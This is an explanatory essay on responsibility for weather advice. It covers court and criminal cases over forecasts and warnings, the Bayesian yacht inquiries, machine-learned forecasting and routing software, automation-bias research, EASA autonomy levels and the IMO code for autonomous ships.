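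A government buoy on Georges Bank was supposed to report the wind, but its readings had become erratic by early September, and the national weather centre had stopped passing them to forecasters. Officials planned to install a replacement in January. Two other buoys they had meant to use had broken loose and drifted away. The project manager admitted he had not asked whether anyone was available to repair the old one sooner, and the government never told fishermen that its forecasts lacked the buoy's wind data.

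The dead men's families sued, and Tauro, the trial judge, ruled for them. He found that the government had encouraged fishermen to rely on its forecasts and therefore had to take reasonable care of the system behind them. He considered it unreasonable both to leave the buoy broken all autumn and to keep quiet about it. The families' expert calculated that the storm's centre had been 90 to 150 miles from where the forecasters placed it. He said that with correct wind data from the buoy, they would have seen their mistake and could have issued a storm warning by 10:39 on Friday night. The Sea Fever's captain testified that he would have turned back after such a warning and reached port safely.

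Tauro relied on *Indian Towing*, a 1955 Supreme Court case about a lighthouse. The Court had held that the government need not run a lighthouse, but that once it does and sailors rely on the light, it must keep the light working or warn them that it is out.

The government appealed and won. In *Honour Brown, et al. v. United States of America*, Aldrich (1986) based the opinion on the discretionary-function rule. Congress allows people to sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence, but not over how it carries out a discretionary function, "whether or not the discretion involved was abused." Aldrich held that running a weather service was such a function, and that Congress and the agencies should decide how many buoys to maintain and how much to spend on them. A judge who could order better buoys could also order faster computers or more staff.

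Aldrich distinguished the lighthouse case because the government had published a list showing the light as working, which misled sailors. The Weather Service had broadcast a prediction, which fishermen knew could fail, and had not claimed to have wind data from the buoy. If relying on a service were enough to create a duty, he argued, anyone who used any government service could sue and the exception would protect nothing. He also worried that a coast guard that can't afford three buoys to mark a wreck might put out none, rather than be sued for putting out only one.

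The appeals court did not decide whether the broken buoy caused the deaths. It assumed for the sake of argument that leaving the buoy broken was unreasonable, though Aldrich doubted that. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Aldrich's argument is persuasive about spending but weaker about the failure to disclose missing data. Adding "no wind data from Georges Bank" to a broadcast would have cost almost nothing, and a cautious captain might have stayed in port. Aldrich replied that not publishing details of how the forecasting system worked was itself a policy choice, and a reasonable one. The concurring judge, Raymond Pettine, took a narrower view. He thought the government must maintain any particular component it has led people to rely on, but the fishermen had relied on the overall forecast. By his reasoning, a captain who sailed because of a false wind reading broadcast from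 the buoy might have had a claim.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lewis v. United States*, from a later maritime case, describes the two-part test that the Supreme Court set out for the exception in 1991. A court first asks whether the employee had any choice about what to do, and then whether that choice was the kind of policy decision Congress meant to protect. A forecaster who ignores a mandatory instruction to issue a warning would probably fail the first part. The test is harder to apply to a forecaster who misreads a chart, because reading a chart takes judgment but hardly involves policy.

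### Delta Flight 191

On 2 August 1985, Delta Flight 191 flew into a microburst, a small and violent downdraught from a thunderstorm, while trying to land at Dallas/Fort Worth. The crash killed 137 people, including one on the ground. Delta sued the United States to recover what it was paying in compensation, and the widows of the captain and the second officer also sued. The plaintiffs blamed government controllers and weather staff for failing to warn the crew. Including the loss of the aircraft, the claims totalled between $150 million and $200 million. The trial took 14 months, with interruptions.

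Belew (1989), in *In Re Air Crash at Dallas/Fort Worth Airport*, called the duties of pilots and controllers "concurrent", meaning that they apply at the same time. The pilot must keep watching the weather and avoid danger. The controllers' first job is to keep aircraft apart, but they must also warn a pilot of extreme or immediate danger, or of danger that only government staff know about.

The evidence against the government was strong. A meteorologist who was supposed to advise the controllers went to dinner at about 5:25 p.m. without arranging for anyone to watch the radar. The storm first showed on radar at 5:49 and grew severe within about ten minutes. At least five people in the tower saw lightning before the crash, and witnesses described the rain as a wall of water. The crew had heard a controller mention "a little rainshower just north of the airport".

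But the crew had also seen the clouds building for themselves, and just after 6:04 the first officer reported lightning directly ahead. At 6:05:19 their airspeed jumped, a typical sign of a microburst, and within ten seconds it had dropped by 44 knots. The plane hit the ground at 6:05:52.

| Who | What the judge found | Did it cause the crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Negligent in trying to land in a thunderstorm and in not abandoning the approach in time | Yes |
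| Captain | Negligent in not reporting medication to the FAA | No |
| Delta's training department | Lax about wind shear, but not negligent | Not applicable |
| Delta's dispatcher | Not negligent in making no contact after the flight passed New Orleans | Not applicable |
| Tower controllers | Failed in their duty to warn of the storm, but not negligent in keeping the same runway | No |
| Government meteorologist and weather coordinator | Failed in their duty to keep watch | No |

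The government therefore paid nothing, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 1991. Belew reasoned that the crew already had nearly all the information the government could have given them, and that there was no evidence they would have acted differently if somebody had confirmed it. In *Ingham*, by contrast, the pilot needed the missing visibility report.

Belew's conclusion about causation is reasonable but not certain. Less than an hour before the crash, the captain had refused a route through bad weather and accepted a delay, telling the controller, "I'd rather wait for an airplane than, uh, go fight a bunch of weather." He later asked to go around another storm. So he would act on bad weather when he recognised it. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of using the weather radar near the airport, and a call from the tower about a wall of water might have prompted the crew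 to look. But Delta and the widows had to prove that a warning would probably have made a difference, not just that it might have.

The NTSB's 1986 report on the crash had taken a broader view, listing as probable causes the crew's decision to fly into the cloud, the lack of specific training and procedures for wind shear, and the lack of real-time information about it. Belew did not consider the training bad enough to be negligent. The two findings are compatible, because training can meet the standard of the day and still be too weak to prevent a crash.

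### Reassurance before an earthquake

The best-known prosecution of scientific advisers followed the earthquake that struck L'Aquila, in central Italy, early on 6 April 2009 and killed 309 people.

Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and a local technician had alarmed residents with unofficial predictions. On 31 March the national Civil Protection Department brought a group of experts to the city. The experts said a large earthquake was unlikely but that they could not rule one out. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said the scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, an idea most seismologists reject. He also agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine.

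The case against the experts was about reassurance, though news stories often said that prosecutors had charged them with failing to predict an earthquake. Many local people traditionally left their houses after a strong tremor and spent the night outside. Relatives testified that some of the victims had stayed indoors on the night of the earthquake because the authorities had calmed them.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter for 29 of the deaths and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeals court acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both results a year later.

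The final result is easier to defend than the first verdict. The experts had given an uncertain assessment, while De Bernardinis had told the public that it was safe. It would be harsh to imprison scientists for someone else's summary of their opinion, especially one given before the meeting. However, an adviser who hears an official misrepresent the advice should correct the official quickly, whether or not the law requires it.

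Critics usually object that such prosecutions make advisers vague or needlessly gloomy. That harm is real, but a weather briefer who tells a nervous captain "you'll be fine" has gone beyond the forecast. An adviser can avoid such false reassurance without exaggerating the danger, as Stagg did when he refused to guess for Eisenhower.

L'Aquila is an imperfect guide to weather cases. Residents had no commander to weigh the advice for them, and most had no other source to check it against. A captain usually has both the authority and some means to question a briefing, so it would be harder to show that the briefer's words caused the decision.

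### The Bayesian inquiries

The sinking of the superyacht Bayesian in August 2024 led to a safety investigation, a criminal inquiry and several civil claims. The safety investigators and the prosecutors' experts disagree about what happened.

The yacht had anchored off Porticello, Sicily, partly to shelter from the weather. According to MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation into the foundering of the yacht Bayesian* (2025), the captain checked the latest forecast and told the crew on watch to wake him if the wind rose above 20 knots or the anchor dragged. The wind rose from 8 knots at 03:00 to 30 knots by about 03:55, and the deckhand on watch woke the captain at around 04:00. The crew were preparing to turn the yacht into the wind when a much stronger gust knocked it over at 04:06.

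MAIB's final report, published on 19 November 2026, found that severe wind could knock the Bayesian over even with no sails set, and that the yacht's approved stability information did not identify this risk. Yachting World's *Why did the Bayesian sink?* quotes the finding that the crew were "unaware of a critical risk to the vessel". The stability information covered sailing but not lying at anchor with the sails down and the centreboard (a retractable keel) raised. The crew rarely lowered the centreboard at anchor because it made the yacht swing about and pull on the anchor chain.

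The Italian prosecutors' experts blame the crew for the sinking of the *Bayesian*. They found no design fault, according to Antena 3's *Naufragiu Bayesian*, and consider the failure to lower the centreboard an error. They also note that another vessel nearby came through the storm undamaged. The Maritime Executive's *Prosecutors' Report Faults Bayesian's Crew for Sinking* (2026) reports that they called the weather "little more than a squall" and thought the crew had underestimated it.

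The two sides disagree partly because they are asking different questions. MAIB wants to warn yacht designers and captains about a hidden danger, while the prosecutors have to decide whether particular people were criminally careless. A yacht can have an unknown weakness and also a crew that reacted too slowly. But the two sides also disagree about facts. MAIB's chief inspector says the wind reached at least 68 knots, and the study MAIB commissioned found that a gust above 63 knots from the side would probably capsize the yacht. If those figures are right, it is badly wrong to describe the wind as "little more than a squall".

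The centreboard is the other main point of dispute. The approved book required it to be down when sailing but not when at anchor. It seems hard to call leaving it up careless unless the experts can show that a competent captain should have known to lower it anyway. The survival of the other vessel, the Sir Robert Baden Powell, is weaker evidence than it seems, because she had a different hull and rig and dragged her anchor about 400 metres with her engine running.

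The crew's case has weak points too. An Italian forecast had mentioned strong gusts with the thunderstorms, so the captain had some warning, though not of hurricane-force wind. The wind also passed his 20-knot limit some minutes before anyone woke him. A court would have to decide whether those minutes could have saved the yacht, and whether a reasonable person on watch would have called him sooner.

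MAIB has no power to exonerate anyone, and several news outlets have read too much into its report. For example, SuperyachtNews' *Bayesian crew officially exonerated* and Libero Quotidiano's *Sconsiderati, l’equipaggio* both describe the report as clearing the crew of responsibility. MAIB's findings may still help the crew, because an Italian court could hear the same technical evidence from other witnesses.

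By late November 2026 nobody had stood trial over the sinking of the Bayesian. The captain, the engineer and the deckhand on watch were under investigation for negligent shipwreck and multiple manslaughter, according to Blueconomy's *Tragedia del Bayesian, per i periti della procura fu errore umano*. Terranova's *Bayesian, ultime notizie* reported that the experts would file their full report by the end of November and that the prosecutor expected to close the inquiry by the end of the year. The prosecutor can then seek a trial or ask a judge to drop the case.

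The yacht's owner, Revtom, and managers, Camper & Nicholsons, have asked the High Court in London to cap what they may have to pay. According to HeadTopics' *Bayesian Yacht Survivors Sue Over Safety Failures and Liability*, two survivors oppose the cap, alleging that the crew were reckless and that those in charge knew of defects that would probably cause deaths. To defeat such a cap, claimants generally have to prove intent, or recklessness with knowledge of the probable harm. MAIB's finding that nobody had assessed the risk would therefore help the companies, if the court allowed them to use it.

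The Italian company that now owns the builder's brand has also brought a €456 million claim against the yacht's owner and crew for damage to its reputation. British inquests into four of the deaths continue, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which regulates British ships, is also investigating, according to UA.News' *British investigators find Bayesian yacht vulnerable to strong winds*.

MAIB wrote in 2025 that the criminal investigation had restricted its access to the wreck and other important evidence, so its interim findings relied heavily on documents. Prosecutors have good reason to protect evidence, but other yachts may have had the same weakness in the meantime. Shared access under supervision would be better.

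### Records that show who knew what

Most of these cases depended on what somebody knew at a particular minute. These records make that easier to establish afterwards.

| Record | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecast, with its version, time of issue and age of data | Shows whether the adviser took care and whether the commander used the latest version | El Faro's captain compared two storm positions without noticing that one was half a day older |
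| Missing instruments or data | Shows how far anyone should have trusted the forecast | The Georges Bank buoy |
| Who received the advice and when they opened it | Separates a warning that someone ignored from one that never arrived | MAIB could not tell whether Spirit of Discovery's captain saw the second warning |
| Who was on watch and who took over | Shows whose job it was to notice a change | The government meteorologist's dinner break during Flight 191's approach |
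| What the crew could see for themselves | Shows whether missing advice would have made a difference | Flight 191's first officer reporting lightning |
| Who objected, in what words, and the reply | Shows whether the commander had heard the case against going | The third mate's calls to El Faro's captain |
| The decision, its time and the reason for it | Prevents people from inventing a better reason later | The sketchy statement from the Hill Harmony's master |
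| What the adviser said aloud | Catches reassurance that the written advice did not contain | The television interview before the L'Aquila earthquake |

The adviser and the operating company should each keep a copy of the log that nobody can edit without detection, because a log kept only on board can sink with the ship. They should save superseded forecasts as well as the final one, because a weather website that overwrites its forecast every six hours may leave no record of what the captain read.

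People reasonably worry that detailed records will help somebody sue or prosecute them. Some will write defensively, or phone instead of sending a message. But gaps in the record can hurt them too. Nobody on the Flight 191 recording mentioned the weather radar, which was part of the reason Belew concluded that the crew had not used it. If they were checking it silently, mentioning it aloud would have helped their case.

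## When the weather adviser is software

The captains of El Faro and Spirit of Discovery both got much of their weather information from a program, so software advisers are not new, but since 2025 they have taken on more of the work. Programs now produce forecasts without solving the equations of the atmosphere, write the briefing, recommend a route or a delay and, on a few ships, carry out the plan. These four functions are worth distinguishing because a different person can reject the output of each.

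### Four jobs for software

Weather centres use observations to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, and this estimate is called an "analysis". A conventional forecast model starts from an analysis and uses the laws of physics to calculate what happens next. A machine-learned model also starts from an analysis but has no physical equations. Its developers train it on decades of past analyses, from which it learns how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another.

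The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its machine-learned model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025. In July ECMWF (2025) added a set of 51 slightly different forecasts, which shows users the range of possible outcomes. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15 percent smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. The second version of AIFS, introduced in 2026, also forecasts waves. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, report wave-height errors about 10 percent smaller than the physics-based model's.

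The American weather agency, NOAA, has also deployed machine-learned models. One of its 16-day forecasts took about 40 minutes and used 0.3 percent of the computing that the conventional model needs, according to Carrier Management (2026). NOAA's set of 31 AI forecasts stays useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than its conventional equivalent.

Forecasters at these centres can reject a machine-learned forecast because they still run physics-based models beside it and can use those instead. Pilots and ships' masters usually can't, since they receive a finished product and seldom learn which model produced it.

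The second function is putting the forecast into words. *The promising potential of vision language models* (2025) describes a Met Office trial on the Shipping Forecast, the terse bulletin for the seas around Britain. Researchers turned the forecast data into a video and trained a model to write the bulletin from it. The system took under five minutes and was 52 to 62 percent accurate, according to Government Transformation's *Case study*. The scoring counted only exact matches with the forecasters' own words, so a harmless synonym counted as an error. But some words in the bulletin have precise meanings. In a gale warning, "soon" means in 6 to 12 hours and "later" means in more than 12. Swapping them could change the forecast timing of a gale by half a day, and a word-by-word score would treat that like any other mismatch.

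A separate Met Office prototype writes a first draft of the bulletin, and in trials it was as accurate as the forecasters' text, according to Practical Boat Owner. A forecaster who reviews the draft can correct it before any mariner reads it. The AI Connector from ForeFlight, a flight-planning company, collects reports and forecasts and summarizes them in plain English in ChatGPT. No forecaster reviews the summary, so only the pilot can reject it, and doing so properly means reading the originals, which is the work the summary was meant to save. ForeFlight's AI summaries of notices to pilots are a sensible compromise, because a pilot can expand each one to see the original text alongside, according to AVweb's *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs*.

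The third function is recommending what to do. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines use a program called Flyways to look for better routes as weather and traffic change. The airline credited it with saving about 1.2 million gallons of fuel in 2023. A dispatcher can ignore the suggestion, and a captain can refuse to sign for the new route. At sea, Sofar Ocean's Wayfinder recommends routes and speeds to ships under way. The master can decline, but risks a dispute over hire, the payment for chartering the ship. Savings from such tools are hard to verify because they depend on an estimate of the fuel the aircraft or ship would have burned on a route it didn't take.

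Private pilots can buy go/no-go advice from software. *FFBrief*, on the App Store, offers a recommendation "in seconds" for $4.99 a year, and PlaneWX sells a tool that checks a trip against the pilot's own weather limits. Some tools use simpler methods than a language model. According to AIN's *AI in Business Aviation* (2026), Jeff Reis of MyFlight Advisor uses a support vector model for go/no-go decisions, which is a fairly simple statistical method for sorting cases into two groups. He prefers simple models where they are adequate because they are predictable.

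The last function is carrying out the choice. Japan's MEGURI 2040 project has run trials of autonomous navigation with four ships and two control centres ashore, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). A master who rejects the output of such a system has to override it. This is harder than declining advice, because a master can in effect refuse a recommendation by doing nothing, but an automatic turn goes ahead unless the master intervenes.

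### What changes for the person in command

Machine-learned models produce updates faster, but the benefit is limited because they still have to wait for an analysis. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that most such models depend on ECMWF's. Speed also doesn't help if the forecast then takes six hours to reach the bridge, as the storm data on El Faro did. ECMWF's technical advisers find the machine-learned forecasts less "jumpy", meaning they change less from one run to the next. That makes planning easier, but a master could take the consistency as a sign that the forecast is certain.

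The errors are also unfamiliar. AIFS predicts the position of tropical cyclones much better than the physics-based model does, but its errors in their strength are generally larger because it tends to make them too weak (Haiden and Chevallier). A master using AIFS to plan a route past a hurricane would have a better idea of its track but be more likely to underestimate its wind. Someone who has heard only that the new model is 5 to 15 percent better would not think to add a margin for stronger wind.

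Clare and colleagues report that when ECMWF tested the first version of AIFS with an updated analysis, errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20 percent, because the new data differed from what the model had been trained on. ECMWF found the problem before the change went live and retrained the model. Few people on a ship's bridge would think to trace a bad forecast to an upgrade in its input data.

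The reasoning is also harder to see. Stagg could ask his three teams why they disagreed and learn that one trusted upper-air charts and another trusted old weather maps. A machine-learned model's forecast doesn't come with that kind of explanation. A language model will produce one if asked, but it may have little to do with how the forecast was made. On a panel at Corporate Jet Investor Miami, covered by AIN, Matt Liotta of the charter firm FlyExclusive said that a person asked to complete "cleared for runway" would not guess a number they hadn't heard, whereas a language model will supply one.

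Several products may also share the same data. NOAA built its set of AI forecasts by retraining GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, and says they draw on ECMWF data as well as its own. A captain who compares an American AI forecast with a European one is therefore comparing two closely related forecasts.

The invented error rate used earlier for a pilot and a dispatcher shows how much this matters. If two services each miss one storm in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same storm only once in a hundred. But if half of each service's misses come from a flaw in the analysis they share, both will miss those 5 storms in every 100, and coincidence adds slightly to that rate. The second opinion still helps, but both services miss a storm about five times as often as a captain who assumed independent mistakes would expect.

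Finally, every recommended route embeds a trade-off. Suppose that a routing program scores each route by adding the cost of time, at 20,000 a day, to a penalty *w* for each hour in waves above 6 metres, and recommends the lowest total. The direct route takes 10 days, with 30 hours in such waves. The southern route takes 10.5 days and avoids them. The scores are

direct: 200,000 + 30*w*

southern: 210,000

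so the program recommends the southern route only if *w* is above about 333. At 300 it sends the ship through the waves, and at 400 it sends her round. The master sees the same kind of line on the same kind of chart either way. Whoever chose *w* has decided how much discomfort and damage half a day is worth, and may have been a programmer who has never met the owner. PlaneWX's approach, in which the pilot supplies the limits, is better on this point. Routing software could do something similar by showing the runner-up and what it would cost.

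### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

This matters more because people don't reliably notice bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine leaves out. The classic experiments on it come from aviation.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students do a simplified flying task that involved watching gauges. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

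Professionals did no better in a study Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues had published the year before. In a simulator, 25 airline pilots missed about 55 percent of the events that the automation failed to report. When it falsely reported an engine fire that no other instrument supported, the pilots who got the message shut the engine down. Telling some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Later work by the same group found that crews of two did about as badly as pilots on their own, so requiring a second signature may not help much.

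The experiment closest to a go/no-go decision is an older one by Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy, who had 30 airline pilots replan flights around storms using different versions of a planning program. Pilots whose version proposed its own complete route were more likely to choose a poor route when the proposal was poor. The program did not properly account for uncertainty in the weather. The pilots could have done so, but they explored fewer alternatives when the program had already proposed a route.

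These studies date from the 1990s, and the machines are much better now. They make fewer errors for people to catch, but people probably check less when errors are rare. Liotta describes this happening to himself. He says users double-check at first, and then "you get a little bit lazy because it's always right".

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, across many kinds of tasks, that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at a task, and to make the result worse when the AI was better.

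This result counts against the idea that a human check always adds safety. If a forecast model beats the captain at predicting wave height, a captain who adjusts its figures by instinct will usually make them worse. But the captain is still the better judge of whether the lashings will hold. The review therefore supports having the model and its forecasters predict the wave height, and having the captain judge what those waves would do to the ship.

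Changing when people see the advice can also help. Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people a nutrition task with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed bad advice less often than participants who were simply given the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, which may be why software companies rarely sell them. A master could do the same without new software by pencilling in a preferred route before opening the recommended one.

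### Europe's six levels

EASA, the European aviation regulator, sorts AI systems by how much authority they leave to the user. The levels below come from its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The weather examples are not EASA's.

| Level | What the software does | Authority left to the person | Weather example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Summarises forecasts along the route |
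| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Recommends a diversion |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the person's direction | Full | Enters a new route while the pilot watches and can cancel it |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the person supervises | Partial | Shares the replanning with the pilot, each taking some decisions |
| 3A | Decides and acts alone, within safeguards | Limited, after an alert | Diverts by itself and alerts someone if it meets trouble |
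| 3B | Decides and acts unsupervised | None | Diverts with nobody watching |

In November 2025 EASA published its first detailed regulatory proposal on whether people can trust such systems. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and EASA accepted comments on it until February 2026.

The scale is useful mainly because it distinguishes between systems that might otherwise all be called "decision support". Its weak point is the distinction between level 1B and the levels above it. A pilot who gets a recommendation formally keeps full authority, but if the pilot accepts every recommendation within three seconds, the system behaves much like one at level 3. The experiments above suggest that this can easily happen. Because the levels classify only a system's design, an operator also has to find out how people use it.

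The World Economic Forum article *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) suggests that operators and regulators list which decisions software may take alone, which need a person's confirmation, and which it may take alone in an emergency, with a person reviewing them afterwards. For an air taxi facing a thunderstorm, the software could be given only a veto. It could cancel the flight before take-off by itself, since cancelling is rarely dangerous, but would need a person's confirmation to continue if the forecast worsened.

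### A master who may be ashore

In May 2026, the IMO adopted the first international code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July. It applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions that existing rules don't adequately cover. The minimum size is 500 gross tonnage, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

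Under the code, every ship should still have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, but the master may work from a remote operations centre ashore. If anyone is on board, the master should be too. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

The people in charge should be able to understand the system's output, verify its decisions and override it. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. The most important rule for weather is that the navigation system may propose a change to the voyage plan but should not be able to use the new plan until the master has checked and approved it. If conditions call for leaving the planned route, the system should alert the master.

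Under the code, designers should also define the conditions in which each autonomous function can work, including the maximum wind speed and wave height. If the ship as a whole can no longer stay within her operating limits, she should enter a planned and tested "fallback state".

Suppose the forecast worsens at three in the morning while a ship with nobody aboard is crossing the Bay of Biscay. The system proposes waiting to the south and alerts the master ashore, who reads the forecast and approves. This is a better procedure than Spirit of Discovery had, because somebody has to respond to the warning. But suppose the storm has also cut the ship's link to shore. The ship then has to rely on its fallback state. Stopping, for example, is a sensible fallback on a calm day but could leave the ship broadside to the waves in a storm. The code calls for designers to assess that risk and to allow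 for weather when planning communications, but only bad weather will show whether they have done this well.

The code makes the master responsible for the ship and requires logs, kept for at least 30 days, that allow investigators to reconstruct automated decisions. It does not settle who pays after an accident. Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026) points out that existing liability conventions assume a human master and crew working on board. The law firm expects claims against remote operations centres and software developers as well as owners, and suggests that the industry may divide the risk by contract in the meantime. For example, a charterer who wants the master to follow its routing software might agree to pay if the software's wave limit turns out to be wrong.

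### Can a remote master do the job?

Critics doubt that a master ashore can exercise the responsibility the code assigns. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction in an advanced draft of the code. The draft defined an autonomous function as one that runs without human intervention, but also required human oversight of it, so it is unclear whether a fully autonomous function could exist. In practice, autonomy and oversight can coexist if the system steers and a person supervises, but the arrangement then depends on how well that person supervises.

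da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, names the risk more precisely as a "capability gap". A company can make somebody responsible without giving that person the information, time, authority or means to act. The person's name is on the certificate while the ship's behaviour depends on sensors, screens, a satellite link and code that other people designed.

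Distance also weakens the usual case for leaving the decision to the commander, which rests partly on first-hand knowledge of the ship and crew. A master ashore has only sensor data to go on, and is in roughly the position of an airline dispatcher. According to an article in the Nautical Institute's *MASS* series on the question "Where is the Master?", ships should be allowed to sail without a master aboard only where the risks are clearly quantified and emergency help is nearby.

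The worry is less serious than it would be for a cruise ship, because the code allows a remote master only when no one is aboard. A remote master's mistake in a storm can still cause a collision or an oil spill, or endanger the people who go out to recover the ship.

### Someone to blame

The broader criticism is that naming a human decision-maker can be a way of arranging for someone to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, she argues, the human in it takes the legal and moral blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

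The best-known example is a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car driving itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the street. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the operator behind the wheel to intervene. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

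Vasquez deserved some of the blame, having been looking at a phone. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. The simulator experiments had shown two decades earlier that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, so a company that designs such a job should expect some operators to stop watching.

Developers of weather apps do something similar on a smaller scale. According to a notice reproduced by App Store Discounts, the developer of WxBrief Copilot tells pilots that they "remain solely responsible" for verifying the weather through official sources. For a private pilot, that is close to the legal position. But the instruction to check those sources fits badly with an app sold as a way to avoid reading them.

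One argument for naming a commander is that it keeps authority clear. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, argues that the code establishes who is in command when the bridge is empty, because the master must actually be able to intervene and not just be named on a document. Without a named person, an owner could blame the software, the developer could blame the forecast data, and nobody would have had a duty to stop the ship. A named master can also insist on better equipment before accepting the job, which an unnamed committee is unlikely to do.

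Morgan is right that someone must have the authority, but calls the ability to intervene a "hard condition", which is too strong for a voluntary code. Naming someone also doesn't make that person check the advice. In the 1998 experiment, telling pilots they would be held accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Both sides accept that the arrangement is fair only if the commander can actually control the outcome, which an operator can test.

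### Four tests

As a first test, the operator should measure how long a person needs to understand a warning and act, and compare that with how long the ship or aircraft can wait. The comparison must assume a storm, because bad weather reaches every craft in an area at about the same time. Suppose a remote master looks after three ships and needs ten minutes to deal with a warning from each. On most days the warnings come separately, and each ship waits ten minutes. In a storm all three warnings may come together, and the third ship waits half an hour for a decision. If it can safely wait only 20 minutes, one master is not enough for three ships.

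The second is information. The commander should be able to see the age of the data, the models behind the forecast, the limits the software has applied and the next-best option. A quick check is to ask what would make the software recommend something else. A master who can't answer can't tell whether the recommendation suits the ship. The shipyard's poster on Spirit of Discovery would have failed this test, because nothing on it showed that it left out the risk to the propellers.

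Skill is the hardest to measure from records. If a program is right 98 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer accepts 98 percent of its advice, but so does one who rejects 2 percent at random. The operator can tell them apart by planting errors in simulator exercises, such as a route based on yesterday's forecast, and counting how many the reviewer catches. Unlike Eisenhower's practice forecasts, which tested the adviser, these exercises would test the person taking the advice. They should also include correct recommendations that look odd, since a reviewer who rejects everything unusual would reject good advice too.

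The last test is whether people can actually refuse the software's advice. The override has to work, and using it must not ruin the person who does. A company weakens its captains' power to refuse if it ranks them by how often they follow the routing software, even if its manual grants them that power. A charterer does the same by treating every departure from the software's route as a breach. Someone should check what happened to the last few people who refused. If nobody ever has, the software may be excellent, or the consequences of refusing may be too severe.

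| Arrangement | Time | Information | Skill | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot with a go/no-go app | Ample before take-off | Good if the pilot opens the original reports | Varies, and beginners may lean on the app most | Complete |
| Airline dispatcher with a route-suggestion tool | Depends on how many flights the dispatcher handles | Good on traffic and weather, less so on how the tool ranks routes | Certificated | Strong, with a legal duty behind it |
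| Master of a chartered ship with routing software | Usually hours | Good on the ship, poor on the trade-off in the software | High on seamanship, untested on the software | Strong in safety law, but refusing may lead to a claim |
| Remote master of several autonomous ships | May run out in a storm | Only what sensors and the link provide | Sea qualifications plus new training | Depends on an override that works at a distance |

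Some failures are easy to fix, for instance by adding a second master on stormy nights or displaying the software's second-choice route, but some systems act too quickly for anyone to check. When that happens, the operator should stop calling the person at the screen the decision-maker. Whoever set the software's limits and chose to run it in that weather is responsible for the decision and should sign for it before the voyage begins.

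## How other fields divide advice from decision

Doctors, airline pilots, judges and county officials also receive advice that they may have no time or means to check. A doctor may overrule a program that recommends a drug, but a pilot who gets a collision warning must normally obey it within seconds.

The contrast suggests that the person in command should have discretion over slow decisions that need local knowledge, and that advice should be binding when a decision is fast and several people have to act together. Testing this means asking the same questions about each field: who makes the final decision, whether that person may ignore the advice, how much time there is, whether anyone can check the reasoning, and who is accountable for the result.

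### Software that a doctor can check

Clinical decision support is software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. It ranges from reminders that a blood test is due to programs that rank cancer drugs. The clinician makes the final decision and may ignore the software.

In December 2016 Congress excluded some of this software from the legal definition of medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, and it must work from medical information such as a single lab result or a treatment guideline. It must also support a health professional's judgement without replacing it, and let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations so that nobody has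 to rely primarily on the software.

To meet the last condition, FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language who the software is for, what information it uses, and how the developers built and tested it. The software should also show any missing patient information, such as a test result. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure can pass if it names the guidelines it applies and shows how the patient matches them. A program that ranks treatments for depression fails, in FDA's example, because the doctor can't read the full studies behind the ranking or see which of them best fit the patient.

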